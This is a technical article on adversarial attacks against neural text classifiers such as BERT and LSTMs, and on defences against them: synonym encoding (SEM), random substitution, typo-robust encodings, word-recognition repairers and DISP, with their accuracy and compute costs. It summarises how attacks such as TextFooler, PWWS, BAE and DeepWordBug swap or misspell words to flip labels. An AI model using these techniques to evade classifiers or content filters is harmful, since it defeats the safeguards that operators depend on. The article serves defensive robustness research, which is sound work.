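# Adversarial-text detectors and input encoders added to language-processing systems, and what they cost to run

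## Adversarial text and the ways to add a defence around a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and a network that labels ordinary text very well can still mislabel a text after a tiny edit. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the model mislabels it, although a human reader would judge it the same as before.

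Developers can defend a classifier against adversarial text through robust training, which changes how the model learns, or by adding a separate component and leaving the model roughly as it is. One such component, an input encoder, turns many variants of a text into one form before the text reaches the model. Another, a detector, flags or blocks text it classifies as adversarial. The added computation ranges from almost none (looking up each word in a table) to many times that of the protected model (running that model again for every word). Researchers first built these designs for sentiment and topic classifiers, and developers now place related components around large language models.

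### A film review that changes sides

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library that many later studies use to generate attacks, gives an example in which changing one word is enough. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. Readers would still see the review as favourable, and the classifier's confidence does not reveal the error.

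A classifier's confidence doesn't always stay so high after an attack. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) altered a longer review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot". They replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". An LSTM (an older type of network that processes words in sequence) had classified the original as negative with 78.0% confidence, but classified the altered review as positive with 59.8% confidence. A rule that flagged low-confidence answers might have caught this attack, but it would have missed the "spotless" example.

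Both are word-substitution attacks, a type of word-level attack. They swap a few words for synonyms or plausible alternatives until the model's answer changes. Character-level attacks misspell words instead. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the edit with "this film has a special place in my heart", where "heart" becomes "herat". A word-based classifier has a fixed dictionary and maps every string outside it to the same "unknown" entry. The misspelling in effect removes the most telling word from the classifier's input, while a human reader barely notices the change.

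Character-level edits and word substitutions call for different defences. A spell-checker can easily detect character-level edits, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), which also covers attacks that insert or paraphrase sentences. But a spell-checker won't flag a substituted word such as "spotless", which is spelled correctly and fits its context. Most of the encoders and detectors built since 2019 therefore deal with word substitution.

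Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the definition as two conditions. For a classifier $F$, a text $X$ and its altered version $X_{adv}$:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Checking the first condition takes one run of the model. For the second, a program scores how similar the texts are, as a stand-in for human judgement, and the score must reach a threshold $\epsilon$. Tests of whether human readers see the same sentiment in the altered texts have given mixed results. When Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) mixed original and altered texts from three datasets. Annotators named the right sentiment for 90% to 96% of the originals but only 79% to 83% of the texts that Jin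 and colleagues' method had produced.

Some texts that count as adversarial in the test sets aren't adversarial in the strict sense, because readers no longer judge them as they judged the originals. Others are bad English. The same method turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." Flagging that sentence counts as a full success for a detector, though most readers would flag it too. Detection rates on such texts probably overstate the detector's ability somewhat.

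### The attacks that recur in the tests

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can only send texts to the model and observe its outputs. White-box access also exposes the model's parameters, and with them its internal states and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly. Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Anyone can query it, but the model runs on Google's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. A company defending a classifier it rents through such a service also lacks access to the gradients, so it cannot use them to build a detector.

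Five attacks turn up again and again in the evaluations. All of them can steer by the scores that the model returns.

- DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells the words that most influence the classifier's score.
- The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, recombines the ones closest to the wrong label and mutates them with further synonyms. Some detector tests use a later variant, IGA.
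- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, order the swaps by how much each word matters and how far the swap moves the classifier's probability.
- TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, starts with the most influential words and draws replacements from word vectors that place synonyms close together, with checks on part of speech and sentence meaning.
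- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, uses BERT to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence, either as replacements or as insertions.

These attacks were very effective on the classifiers of their day. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words on average. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. These 2019 results are for small classifiers trained for one task, and they don't carry over to a present-day large language model. Even so, detectors were still usually tested on BERT classifiers as late as 2026.

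A detector that looks for odd words should find replacements from a thesaurus more easily than replacements from BERT. A thesaurus doesn't account for context and often supplies a rare or slightly wrong word. BERT's suggestions fit the grammar, but they can reverse the meaning. For "the food was good" it may well suggest "bad", so Garg and Ramakrishnan filter its suggestions with a similarity score.

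TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing attacks directly, because each attack came with its own constraints. A higher success rate may reflect a better search method or just looser rules about what counts as the same text. A defence that stops the attack with the highest success rate is therefore not necessarily strong.

### Where a component can sit

The simplest place to add a defence is in front of the model. An input encoder rewrites every text, clean or adversarial. The Synonym Encoding Method, for instance, gives all members of a synonym group one code, so "perfect" and "spotless", if they share a group, become identical before classification. A repairer also works in front of the model but replaces only the words it identifies as suspicious. Neither requires access to the model's internals, although the model may need retraining on encoded text.

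A detector can instead alter the text, query the protected model again and compare the answers. A query is one forward pass, or one run of the model on one text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *RTD-Guard*. An attack usually pushes a text just past the boundary between two labels by changing a few carefully chosen words. Altering those words tends to restore the original label, whereas a clean text usually keeps its label after small random changes. The approach needs black-box access with scores. The amount of computation depends on how many altered copies the detector tries, and the word-by-word detector of Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, tries one for every word.

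A detector with white-box access can use the model's internal states or gradients to look for texts whose internal representation lies far from that of normal texts, or for single words that have an unusually large effect on the result. The model's ordinary pass over the text already produces much of the necessary information. But the detector depends on one particular model, so whoever replaces the model has to recalibrate or rebuild the detector.

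The last place to add a defence is after the model, where it checks the output. A sentiment classifier outputs a label and some scores, so there is little to check. This position becomes important for a language model that writes paragraphs, because there is far more output to check.

A detector classifies a text as adversarial or not, and someone must then decide whether to refuse it, send it to a human or ask for another wording. A repairer produces a new text, and the model answers every time. The repairer's mistakes are harder to notice, because if it replaces an important word in an innocent review, the user gets a wrong label and no warning. Mosca and colleagues make a similar distinction between methods that identify attacks explicitly and methods that help the model cope without identifying them. Some systems do both, first finding the suspicious words and then restoring them.

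### Counting the cost

For one text, the cost of a protected classifier is

$$C = q \cdot c_f + c_a$$

where $q$ is the number of forward passes through the protected model, $c_f$ is the cost of one such pass, and $c_a$ is the cost of running whatever the defence adds, such as a lookup table or a second network. An unprotected classifier has $q = 1$ and $c_a = 0$. Everything above that is overhead. A synonym table keeps $q$ at 1 and adds almost nothing. A detector that compares the original text with one altered copy has $q = 2$. One that tests each of $L$ words separately has $q = L + 1$.

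Zhu and colleagues ran a BERT classifier over 2,444 short news items in 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, which puts $c_f$ at about 3.6 milliseconds. The median item has 44 words, so testing every word would take 45 passes, or roughly 0.16 seconds of machine time by this formula. The total time grows faster than the length of the text, because each pass also takes longer. Doubling the length doubles the number of passes and at least roughly doubles the time per pass, so the total goes up about fourfold.

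The formula does not account for the backward pass through the network that gradients require in addition to the forward pass. The backward pass usually takes more compute than the forward one, so a gradient-based detector can be slow even when $q$ is small.

Some of the computation a defence needs is done only once, such as generating the adversarial examples that a detector learns from. Mosca and colleagues trained one version of their detector on 1,500 normal and 1,500 adversarial film reviews. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, so making 1,500 adversarial reviews with it would take about 1.7 million forward passes. The genetic attack took 43.5 seconds per successful review on a 2018-era graphics card, or about 18 hours for 1,500. Retraining the protected model is also done only once, at least until the model or the attacks change.

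A defence that adds a network takes up memory even when no text is arriving. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, or about 440 megabytes at four bytes each. The network that Zhu and colleagues add has 335 million parameters in its largest version, so a defence can be larger than the classifier it protects.

Latency, the time one user waits for an answer, depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel as well as on the total. A program can prepare all the one-word-missing copies of a review at the start, then run them as one batch on a graphics card or split them among several machines. With enough idle hardware, the user waits little longer than for a single pass, though the operator still has to run all 45. On a busy server, the extra passes compete with other users' requests, and much of the delay returns. Other steps must run in order, because a repairer has to finish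 before the classifier can start, and a detector has to choose which words to mask before it can run the masked copy. The 3.6 milliseconds above is machine time averaged over a whole collection, so it is a poor guide to how long any one user would wait.

Operators can reduce average compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight detector checks every text and sends only suspicious ones to a detector that needs more compute. If 5% of texts go on to a second stage that takes 45 passes, that stage adds an average of 2.25 passes per text. However, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first one misses.

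### How the tests keep score

With an encoder or a repairer, the model still gives an answer, so the natural measure is its accuracy on clean texts and under attack. A good defence raises accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on clean texts very much.

Detectors need other measures. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags wrongly. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

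$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as adversarial. AUC measures performance across all thresholds, as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. The true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate is the share of adversarial texts the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags one clean text in ten. That setting would produce many false alarms in a service where nearly all texts are clean.

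In the usual tests, the attack also targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test, which Mosca and colleagues left to future work.

F1 can change little while the false positive rate, which matters to an operator, rises sharply. On a test set that was half adversarial, Mosca and colleagues lowered their detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15. The share of attacks it caught rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, and F1, averaged over the adversarial and clean classes, fell only from 92.4 to 90.3. The false positive rate rose by about two thirds, from 10.5% to 17.7%.

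## The Synonym Encoding Method: one code for each group of synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) protects a classifier with a lookup table. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) sort a vocabulary into groups of near-synonyms and pick one word to stand for each group. The encoder replaces every word of an incoming text with the word for its group, and the classifier receives only the result. The paper first appeared as *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, and some later work cites it under that title.

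SEM is an input encoder that treats clean and adversarial text alike. It does not alert the operator to attacks, so there is no threshold to set and no false positive rate to measure. Some surveys describe a detection step that the algorithm does not contain. Goyal and colleagues write that the encoder is responsible for identifying synonym-substitution attacks, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), an earlier survey, describes a network that checks for perturbations.

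### Building the table

The method identifies synonyms using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar use near each other. Ordinary word vectors are a poor guide to synonyms because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so lie close together. Wang and colleagues therefore use counter-fitted GloVe vectors. GloVe is a widely used public set of word vectors, and counter-fitting pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart.

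For a word $w$, the synonym set contains up to $k$ nearest words, all of them closer than a distance $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(w,\delta,k) = \{\hat{w}^1,\dots,\hat{w}^k \;:\; \lVert w-\hat{w}^1\rVert_2 \le \dots \le \lVert w-\hat{w}^k\rVert_2 < \delta\}$$

The chosen values are $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The program sorts the vocabulary by frequency, most common word first, and goes through it once. If a word already has a code, the program moves on. Otherwise it does two things:

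1. It looks for words in the synonym set that already have a code. If there are any, the new word takes the code of the closest one. If there are none, the word becomes its own code.
2. It gives that code to every word in the synonym set that still lacks one.

Developers then encode the original training set with the table and train the classifier on the result as usual. They need no extra data and don't change the network's architecture.

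An invented example shows what the procedure does. Take four words, in order of frequency: "good", "great", "excellent", "superb". Their distances are:

| | great | excellent | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **good** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **great** | | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **excellent** | | | 0.4 |

The program begins with "good". Only "great" lies within 0.5 of it, and "great" has no code yet, so the program assigns the code "good" to both words. It then skips "great", which already has a code. "Excellent" has two neighbours in range, "great" at 0.3 and "superb" at 0.4. Since "great" has the code "good", the program assigns that code to "excellent" and "superb" too, so all four words share it.

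So "good" and "superb" end up in one group although they lie 0.9 apart, nearly twice the limit. The limit applies to each link in a chain of words, but the algorithm allows chains of any length.

The order in which words are given codes also matters. Suppose "superb" were the second most common word instead of the least common. "Good" would still share its code with "great". But the only neighbour of "superb" is "excellent", which would not yet have a code, so "superb" would become its own code and share it with "excellent". "Great" and "excellent", the closest pair in the example, would then have different codes, and an attacker could change the classifier's input by swapping one for the other.

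Wang and colleagues motivate their method with an ideal encoder $E$ that maps every neighbouring text $x'$ back to the original, so that $E(x') = x$. The reordered example shows how the algorithm can fall short of that ideal, so SEM comes without a guarantee and has to be tested by experiment. When they went through the vocabulary in random order, the encoder gave much weaker protection, though still more than adversarial training (adding attacked texts to the training set). Sorting only the 5,000 most frequent words restored most of the protection for the convolutional and recurrent networks, and 400 words were enough for BERT. The order made little difference to accuracy on clean text.

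They also chose $\delta$ and $k$ by experiment, trying distances from 0 to 1.2 and between 5 and 15 neighbours on IMDB. Values that are too small leave true synonyms with separate codes, while values that are too large group words that aren't synonyms. Accuracy under attack peaked at $\delta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, though $k$ had little effect on BERT's accuracy. The main results use the same attacks, so this tuning probably raises the IMDB figures slightly.

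### Results on BERT and older networks

The main test covers three datasets: IMDB film reviews, AG's News (news items in four topics) and Yahoo! Answers (questions in ten topics). The classifiers are a Word-CNN (a convolutional network that processes short runs of words), an LSTM, a Bi-LSTM (which processes the text in both directions) and BERT. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 correctly classified texts per dataset and model and attacked them with PWWS, the genetic attack, and a greedy search that at each step makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence in the true label. The attacks ran against each model with its defence in place, so they could use the defended model's scores to find swaps that got past the encoder.

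These are the accuracies on IMDB, in percent, without an attack and under PWWS. The certified baseline is interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network to give the same answer under every allowed substitution.

| Classifier | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | IBP, clean | IBP, attacked | SEM, clean | SEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-CNN | 88.7 | 4.4 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 71.1 |
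| LSTM | 87.3 | 2.2 | 79.5 | 70.0 | 86.8 | 77.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 88.2 | 1.8 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 40.7 | not run | not run | 89.5 | 89.3 |

An undefended BERT's accuracy falls from 92.3% on clean text to 40.7% under attack. With the encoder, it scores 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under attack. With adversarial training, which in this test meant adding PWWS examples equal to 10% of the training set, BERT scored 52.2% under the same attack and the Word-CNN only 5.3%.

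SEM's results against IBP are more mixed. On IMDB, the two methods do not clearly differ in the Word-CNN's accuracy under attack, because a figure near 70% measured on 200 texts has a margin of error of about six points either way. SEM's clean accuracy there is eight points higher. On the other two datasets, IBP protected the Word-CNN better, with accuracy under attack of 86.0% against SEM's 80.5% on AG's News and 61.0% against 52.6% on Yahoo! Answers. But IBP did badly with recurrent networks on Yahoo! Answers, where the LSTM's clean accuracy dropped to 51.2%, compared with 69.0% for SEM. Wang and colleagues did not run IBP on BERT because other researchers had found models of that size too hard to certify tightly.

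Some of the IMDB figures, such as 4.4% and 77.3%, cannot be shares of 200 texts, which are always multiples of 0.5%. Many of the IMDB figures fit a rescaling that multiplies the share of texts that survived the attack by the clean accuracy. For the undefended Word-CNN, 5% of 88.7% gives the reported 4.4%. The AG's News figures show no sign of this rescaling, so it is safer to compare methods within a dataset than across datasets. The main result is unaffected, because rescaling could not produce a gap as wide as the one between 40.7% and 89.3%.

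With the encoder, BERT lost almost no accuracy under attack on IMDB, but on Yahoo! Answers its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 66.8% under PWWS. The encoder is the same for every network, so some swaps must get through in every case, and the networks differ in how much those swaps affect them.

An attacker who can't query the protected model might generate adversarial texts that fool another model and use those instead. In a test of this on AG's News, PWWS texts that fooled an undefended LSTM reduced an undefended Bi-LSTM's accuracy to 67.5%, while a Bi-LSTM with SEM scored 90.5%. With BERT, SEM slightly lowered accuracy on those texts, from 93.0% without a defence to 90.5%.

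### What the encoder costs

SEM adds one table lookup per word and no extra forward pass. At four bytes per entry, the table for a 50,000-word vocabulary takes up only 200 kilobytes.

The method clusters the words only once. Comparing every pair among 50,000 words requires calculating 1.25 billion distances. By a rough count, if each word's vector has 300 numbers, this takes about as much arithmetic as running BERT on a short news item 100 times.

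Retraining uses more resources than any other step. It uses the original training set without enlarging it, and Wang and colleagues report that on Yahoo! Answers the model even converged faster than with normal training, which they attribute to the simpler encoded text. A developer who is about to train a classifier anyway therefore needs almost no extra resources. A developer whose classifier is already in use has to retrain it, and a company that rents its classifier through an outside service can't use the method in this form.

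The table also needs some upkeep. New product names and slang have no entry until someone adds them, and a new word can link groups that used to be separate. If the codes of existing words change, the classifier needs retraining.

The encoder also lowers accuracy on clean text, which no attacker has altered. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the loss ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The largest loss was for BERT on IMDB, where it amounts to 28 more wrong labels per thousand ordinary reviews. If a service is rarely attacked, these extra errors may well outnumber the attacks that the encoder stops.

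### When attack and defence share a thesaurus

The most serious objection to these results is that the attacks apparently drew their synonyms from the same source as the defense. Wang and colleagues write that, for a fair comparison, they built the synonym set from counter-fitted GloVe vectors for all methods. That would include PWWS, which in its original form takes synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus. The genetic attack, as they define it, draws its candidates from $\mathrm{Syn}(w,\delta,k)$, the same function that builds the codes.

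If an attack can only propose words that the encoder also treats as neighbours, most of them already share a code with the word they replace. A swap can succeed only between neighbours with different codes, such as "great" and "excellent" in the reordered example. The test then measures how well the clustering covers its own lists of neighbours. It doesn't show how the encoder handles an attacker who uses a different thesaurus.

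Real attackers can do that. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, defines the attack with synonym sets that the adversary chooses. It sorts defences by whether they depend on a predefined set, and SEM depends entirely on one. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call access to the attacker's synonym set unrealistic. They are criticising certified defences, but the criticism also applies to SEM.

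Their paper also has the most recent figures for SEM. It compares defences on 1,000 sampled texts per dataset under three attacks that take synonyms from different sources. PWWS uses WordNet, the genetic attack uses counter-fitted vectors, and a particle swarm attack uses HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words down into units of meaning. SEM's accuracy is similar under all three, so a synonym source shared with the attack can't fully explain its success. On IMDB, a Bi-LSTM with SEM scores 61.9% with WordNet synonyms, 63.7% with counter-fitted ones and 62.2% with HowNet, while an undefended one scores below 2% each time. Yahoo! Answers shows the same pattern, with 57.0%, 56.1% and 55.4%.

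That looks like a good answer to the objection, but I would not lean on it too heavily.

Bouri and Saoud also use a common perturbation setting, the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe space. If this setting also limited the attacks, the three synonym sources differed less than their names suggest. Such comparisons often reuse baseline figures from earlier papers, so the evidence may be older than the paper.

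The level of protection is lower as well. In the 2019 test, the Bi-LSTM scored 76.1% under PWWS and 71.6% under the genetic attack. SEM did worse in the later test even where both tests used counter-fitted synonyms, so the synonym source can't explain all of the drop. The networks and samples also differ. On IMDB, SEM came last under attack among the five defences compared, though it kept more clean accuracy than the three older ones. The same paper compares eleven other defences on BERT but leaves SEM out, so it has no figure to compare with the 89.3%.

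Changing the thesaurus doesn't help against edits other than substitutions. BAE can also insert words, and because the encoder maps words one by one, an inserted word still reaches the classifier.

### Merging words that differ in meaning

Replacing "superb" with "good" discards information, and words that are synonyms in one context may not be in another. To see whether this would hurt classification, Wang and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in AG's News test items with arbitrary words from the dictionary and tested a normally trained Word-CNN on the result. Its accuracy dropped by only 2.4%, and they concluded that text classifiers tolerate this sort of interference.

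The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A news item about football contains many words that indicate sport, and random replacement leaves most of them unchanged. SEM, however, merges words throughout the vocabulary, including those that indicate the label. The small loss of clean accuracy in the main results is better evidence because it measures the effect of the encoder itself.

However, all three datasets have coarse labels. "Good" and "superb" both indicate a positive review, so a classifier that only separates positive from negative doesn't need the difference between them, but one that predicts star ratings would need it to tell four stars from five. Chaining makes the problem worse because it can put words that aren't synonyms in the same group.

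The neighbour lists can also include words that aren't synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) gives the counter-fitted neighbours of "on", which include "toward", "about", "days" and "throughout", along with the French "sur" and "pour" and the Spanish "sobre". SEM's limits on distance and number would shorten such a list, but the remaining words might still not be synonyms. Attacks that use the same vectors make the same poor swaps, so giving these words one code does block some attacks, but it also removes differences in meaning from ordinary text.

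A less drastic option keeps the words distinct but moves their vectors closer together. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does this during training, with a penalty that pulls each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and away from those of other words. The classifier can still tell "good" from "superb", and the penalty adds only a little training time.

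### Random Substitution Encoding

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, object that a fixed table of codes gives the classifier only one encoded version of each training text. The classifier may still misclassify an adversarial text whose encoding is far from all of those versions.

For each text, their encoder, RSE, instead draws a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum, picks that share of the words at random, and replaces each with a random synonym. The classifier trains on a different variant of every text in each round, always with the original label. RSE also makes random swaps at test time, which may undo some of the attacker's word choices. It still needs only one forward pass per text, and the training set doesn't grow.

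Wang and Wang report that, under the PWWS attack on IMDB, an LSTM reaches 82.2% accuracy with RSE and 77.3% with SEM, while a Word-CNN reaches 81.2% and 71.1%. On Yahoo! Answers, RSE leads by 7 to 10 points. But they had no code for SEM and copied its figures from the SEM paper, which tested different networks. The LSTM in that paper had three layers of 128 units, while theirs had two layers of 100.

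Some of the copied figures have also changed since. Wang and Wang call SEM's performance on AG's News unacceptable for the Word-CNN, because accuracy under attack was 67.6%. In the later version of the SEM paper, that figure is 80.5%, and the figure for the LSTM is 86.5%, which is higher than RSE's 84.2%. RSE may be better than SEM on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, but this comparison is not enough to establish that.

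Because of the randomness, the same text can receive different labels at different times, which makes decisions harder to explain. The randomness also adds noise to the scores that guide an attack such as PWWS. PWWS does not average scores over repeated queries, but an attacker who knew about the defence could send each candidate several times and do so. Some of the measured protection may therefore come from this noise, and an adaptive attack could remove that part.

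### Robust Encodings for misspellings

Codes can merge misspellings as well as synonyms. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) built an encoder called RobEn to defend against an attacker who can make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or changing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters of each word must stay in place. Even under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible variants.

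RobEn starts from 100,000 common English words and links any two that share a possible typo. For example, it links "at" and "aunt" because both can become "aut". The simplest version gives each set of connected words one code. This causes the same chaining as in SEM. "At" and "about" share no typo, but they get the same code because other linked words connect them.

A second version weighs two goals against each other. Stability means that all the typos of a word lead to few different codes. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that a classifier can still do its job. For a clustering $C$, the program looks for a high value of

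$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)| \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert \vec{v}_i - \vec{\mu}_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of a word and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes that its typos can receive. Each word has an indicator vector $\vec{v}_i$, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and $\vec{\mu}_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its group. The program starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that improves $\Phi$ the most, until no merger improves it. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3.

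Under the fidelity term, merging a rare word into another adds little loss. For two single words with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the loss works out to $2pq/(p+q)$. Merging two words that each make up 0.4% of running text gives a loss of 0.004. Merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.0001% gives a loss of about 0.000002, which is two thousand times smaller. So "abet" can join "at" with almost no loss, while "at" and "about" stay apart. SEM has no such term and merges two very common words as readily as a common and a rare one.

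Because so few encoded versions of a text are possible, a program can try them all. In the second version, 66% of the film-review sentences in one test set have a single encoding, whatever typos the attacker picks. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute exact accuracy against the worst possible choice of typos. SEM's accuracy was measured against only three attack searches, which may have missed successful attacks. Jones and colleagues note that their framework extends to synonyms, so worst-case accuracy could be computed the same way for a fixed synonym list.

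Averaged over six language-understanding tasks, BERT with RobEn reached 71.3% on this worst-case measure. BERT with a neural spelling corrector got 35.3% against a limited search, so its worst-case accuracy is even lower. But RobEn also reduced BERT's average accuracy on text without typos from 86.2% to 76.1%. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. SEM loses much less accuracy, but it was tested only on sentiment and topic classification, where losing a few distinctions between words matters less.

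Encoding text at run time is again just a lookup. The clustering takes more computation than SEM's, because each round may have to score every pair of linked groups and there can be as many rounds as words. But developers can reuse one set of codes for any number of tasks, and only have to train each task's classifier on the encoded text.

Jones and colleagues also tried an attack that scrambles the inner letters of a word. An encoder can be perfectly stable against this attack if it codes each word by its first letter, its last letter and the sorted letters in between, because shuffling the inner letters doesn't change that code. BERT with this encoder averaged 81.4% both with and without the attack, while ordinary BERT dropped from 86.2% to 15.7%.

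These guarantees cover only the permitted edits. When *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) retested RobEn on film-review sentences, a stronger attack succeeded on 0.96% of texts under the original typo rules and on 100% when those rules were removed.

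## Repairing suspicious words before classification: word recognition, DISP and FGWS

SEM and RobEn (the typo encoder of Jones and colleagues) replace words by fixed rules, whether or not anyone has tampered with the text. A repairer tries to change only the words that look altered. When it works, the classifier receives something close to the original text and doesn't need retraining. But a repairer can fail to find the right words or to choose good replacements, even when nobody has attacked the text.

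### A spelling recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a small network in front of a sentiment classifier to recognise misspelt words. Their attacker can add, drop or swap letters inside a word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but leaves alone the first and last letters, words of fewer than four letters, and very common words. The attack tries every permitted single edit until the label changes. One edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%. Human readers still recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews.

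The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same description, so swapping inner letters does not change the recogniser's prediction. An LSTM processes the descriptions in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position, using the rest of the sentence as context. In an example on the *adversarial misspellings* code page, "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" becomes "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". Training needs only ordinary unlabelled text, because a program can misspell the words and train the network to restore them.

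The network knows 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything else. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never occur in the training reviews, so Pruthi and colleagues needed a rule for unknown words, which they call a back-off. They tried three:

- Pass-through leaves the word as it is, misspelling included.
- The neutral back-off replaces it with a word that carries no sentiment, such as "a".
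- The background back-off hands it to another recogniser, trained on a larger set of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent with each back-off. The word error rate is the percentage of words that the recogniser gets wrong when the attacker misspells every permitted word.

| Defence | Word error rate | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
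| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training hardly helps, while every version of the recogniser restores at least half of the accuracy that one edit removes. Oddly, the neutral back-off protects BERT best although it gets the most words wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. For a sentence with $n$ possible misspelt versions, of which $u$ still differ from one another after passing through the recogniser, it is the average

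$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u}{n}\right]$$

Low sensitivity leaves the attacker few different inputs to try. If a recogniser turns ten misspellings into the same wrong word, the attacker has one chance to change the label, rather than the ten they would have if each misspelling became a different word. For classifiers that process pieces of words, such as BERT, sensitivity is 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

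This also explains why BERT lost more accuracy than an older network that looks up whole words. BERT splits an unfamiliar string into pieces, so each misspelling produces a new input. The older network turns nearly all misspellings into the same "unknown" entry, and one edit reduced its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%.

The recogniser adds little computation. By a rough count from the published dimensions, it has about 1.1 million parameters, or 1% of BERT's, and the background version has about 8 million. The protected model still runs once per text, but only after the recogniser finishes, which adds some latency. A developer can train the recogniser once and put it in front of several classifiers.

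Word recognition protects a classifier less as the number of edits grows. When Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, BERT was far less accurate with a neural spelling corrector than with RobEn. Word-substitution attacks also introduce no misspellings for a corrector to fix.

### DISP: finding the altered word and estimating the original

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, extended repair to words that are spelled correctly but don't belong. Their system, DISP, uses two BERT networks besides the protected classifier:

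1. A discriminator processes the whole text and labels each token (a word or a piece of one) as altered or unaltered.
2. For each token that the discriminator flags, an estimator receives a five-token window with the suspicious token blanked out in the middle. It outputs a list of 300 numbers, an estimate of the missing word's vector.
3. A search finds the known word whose vector is nearest to the estimate and puts it into the text.
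4. The protected classifier labels the repaired text.

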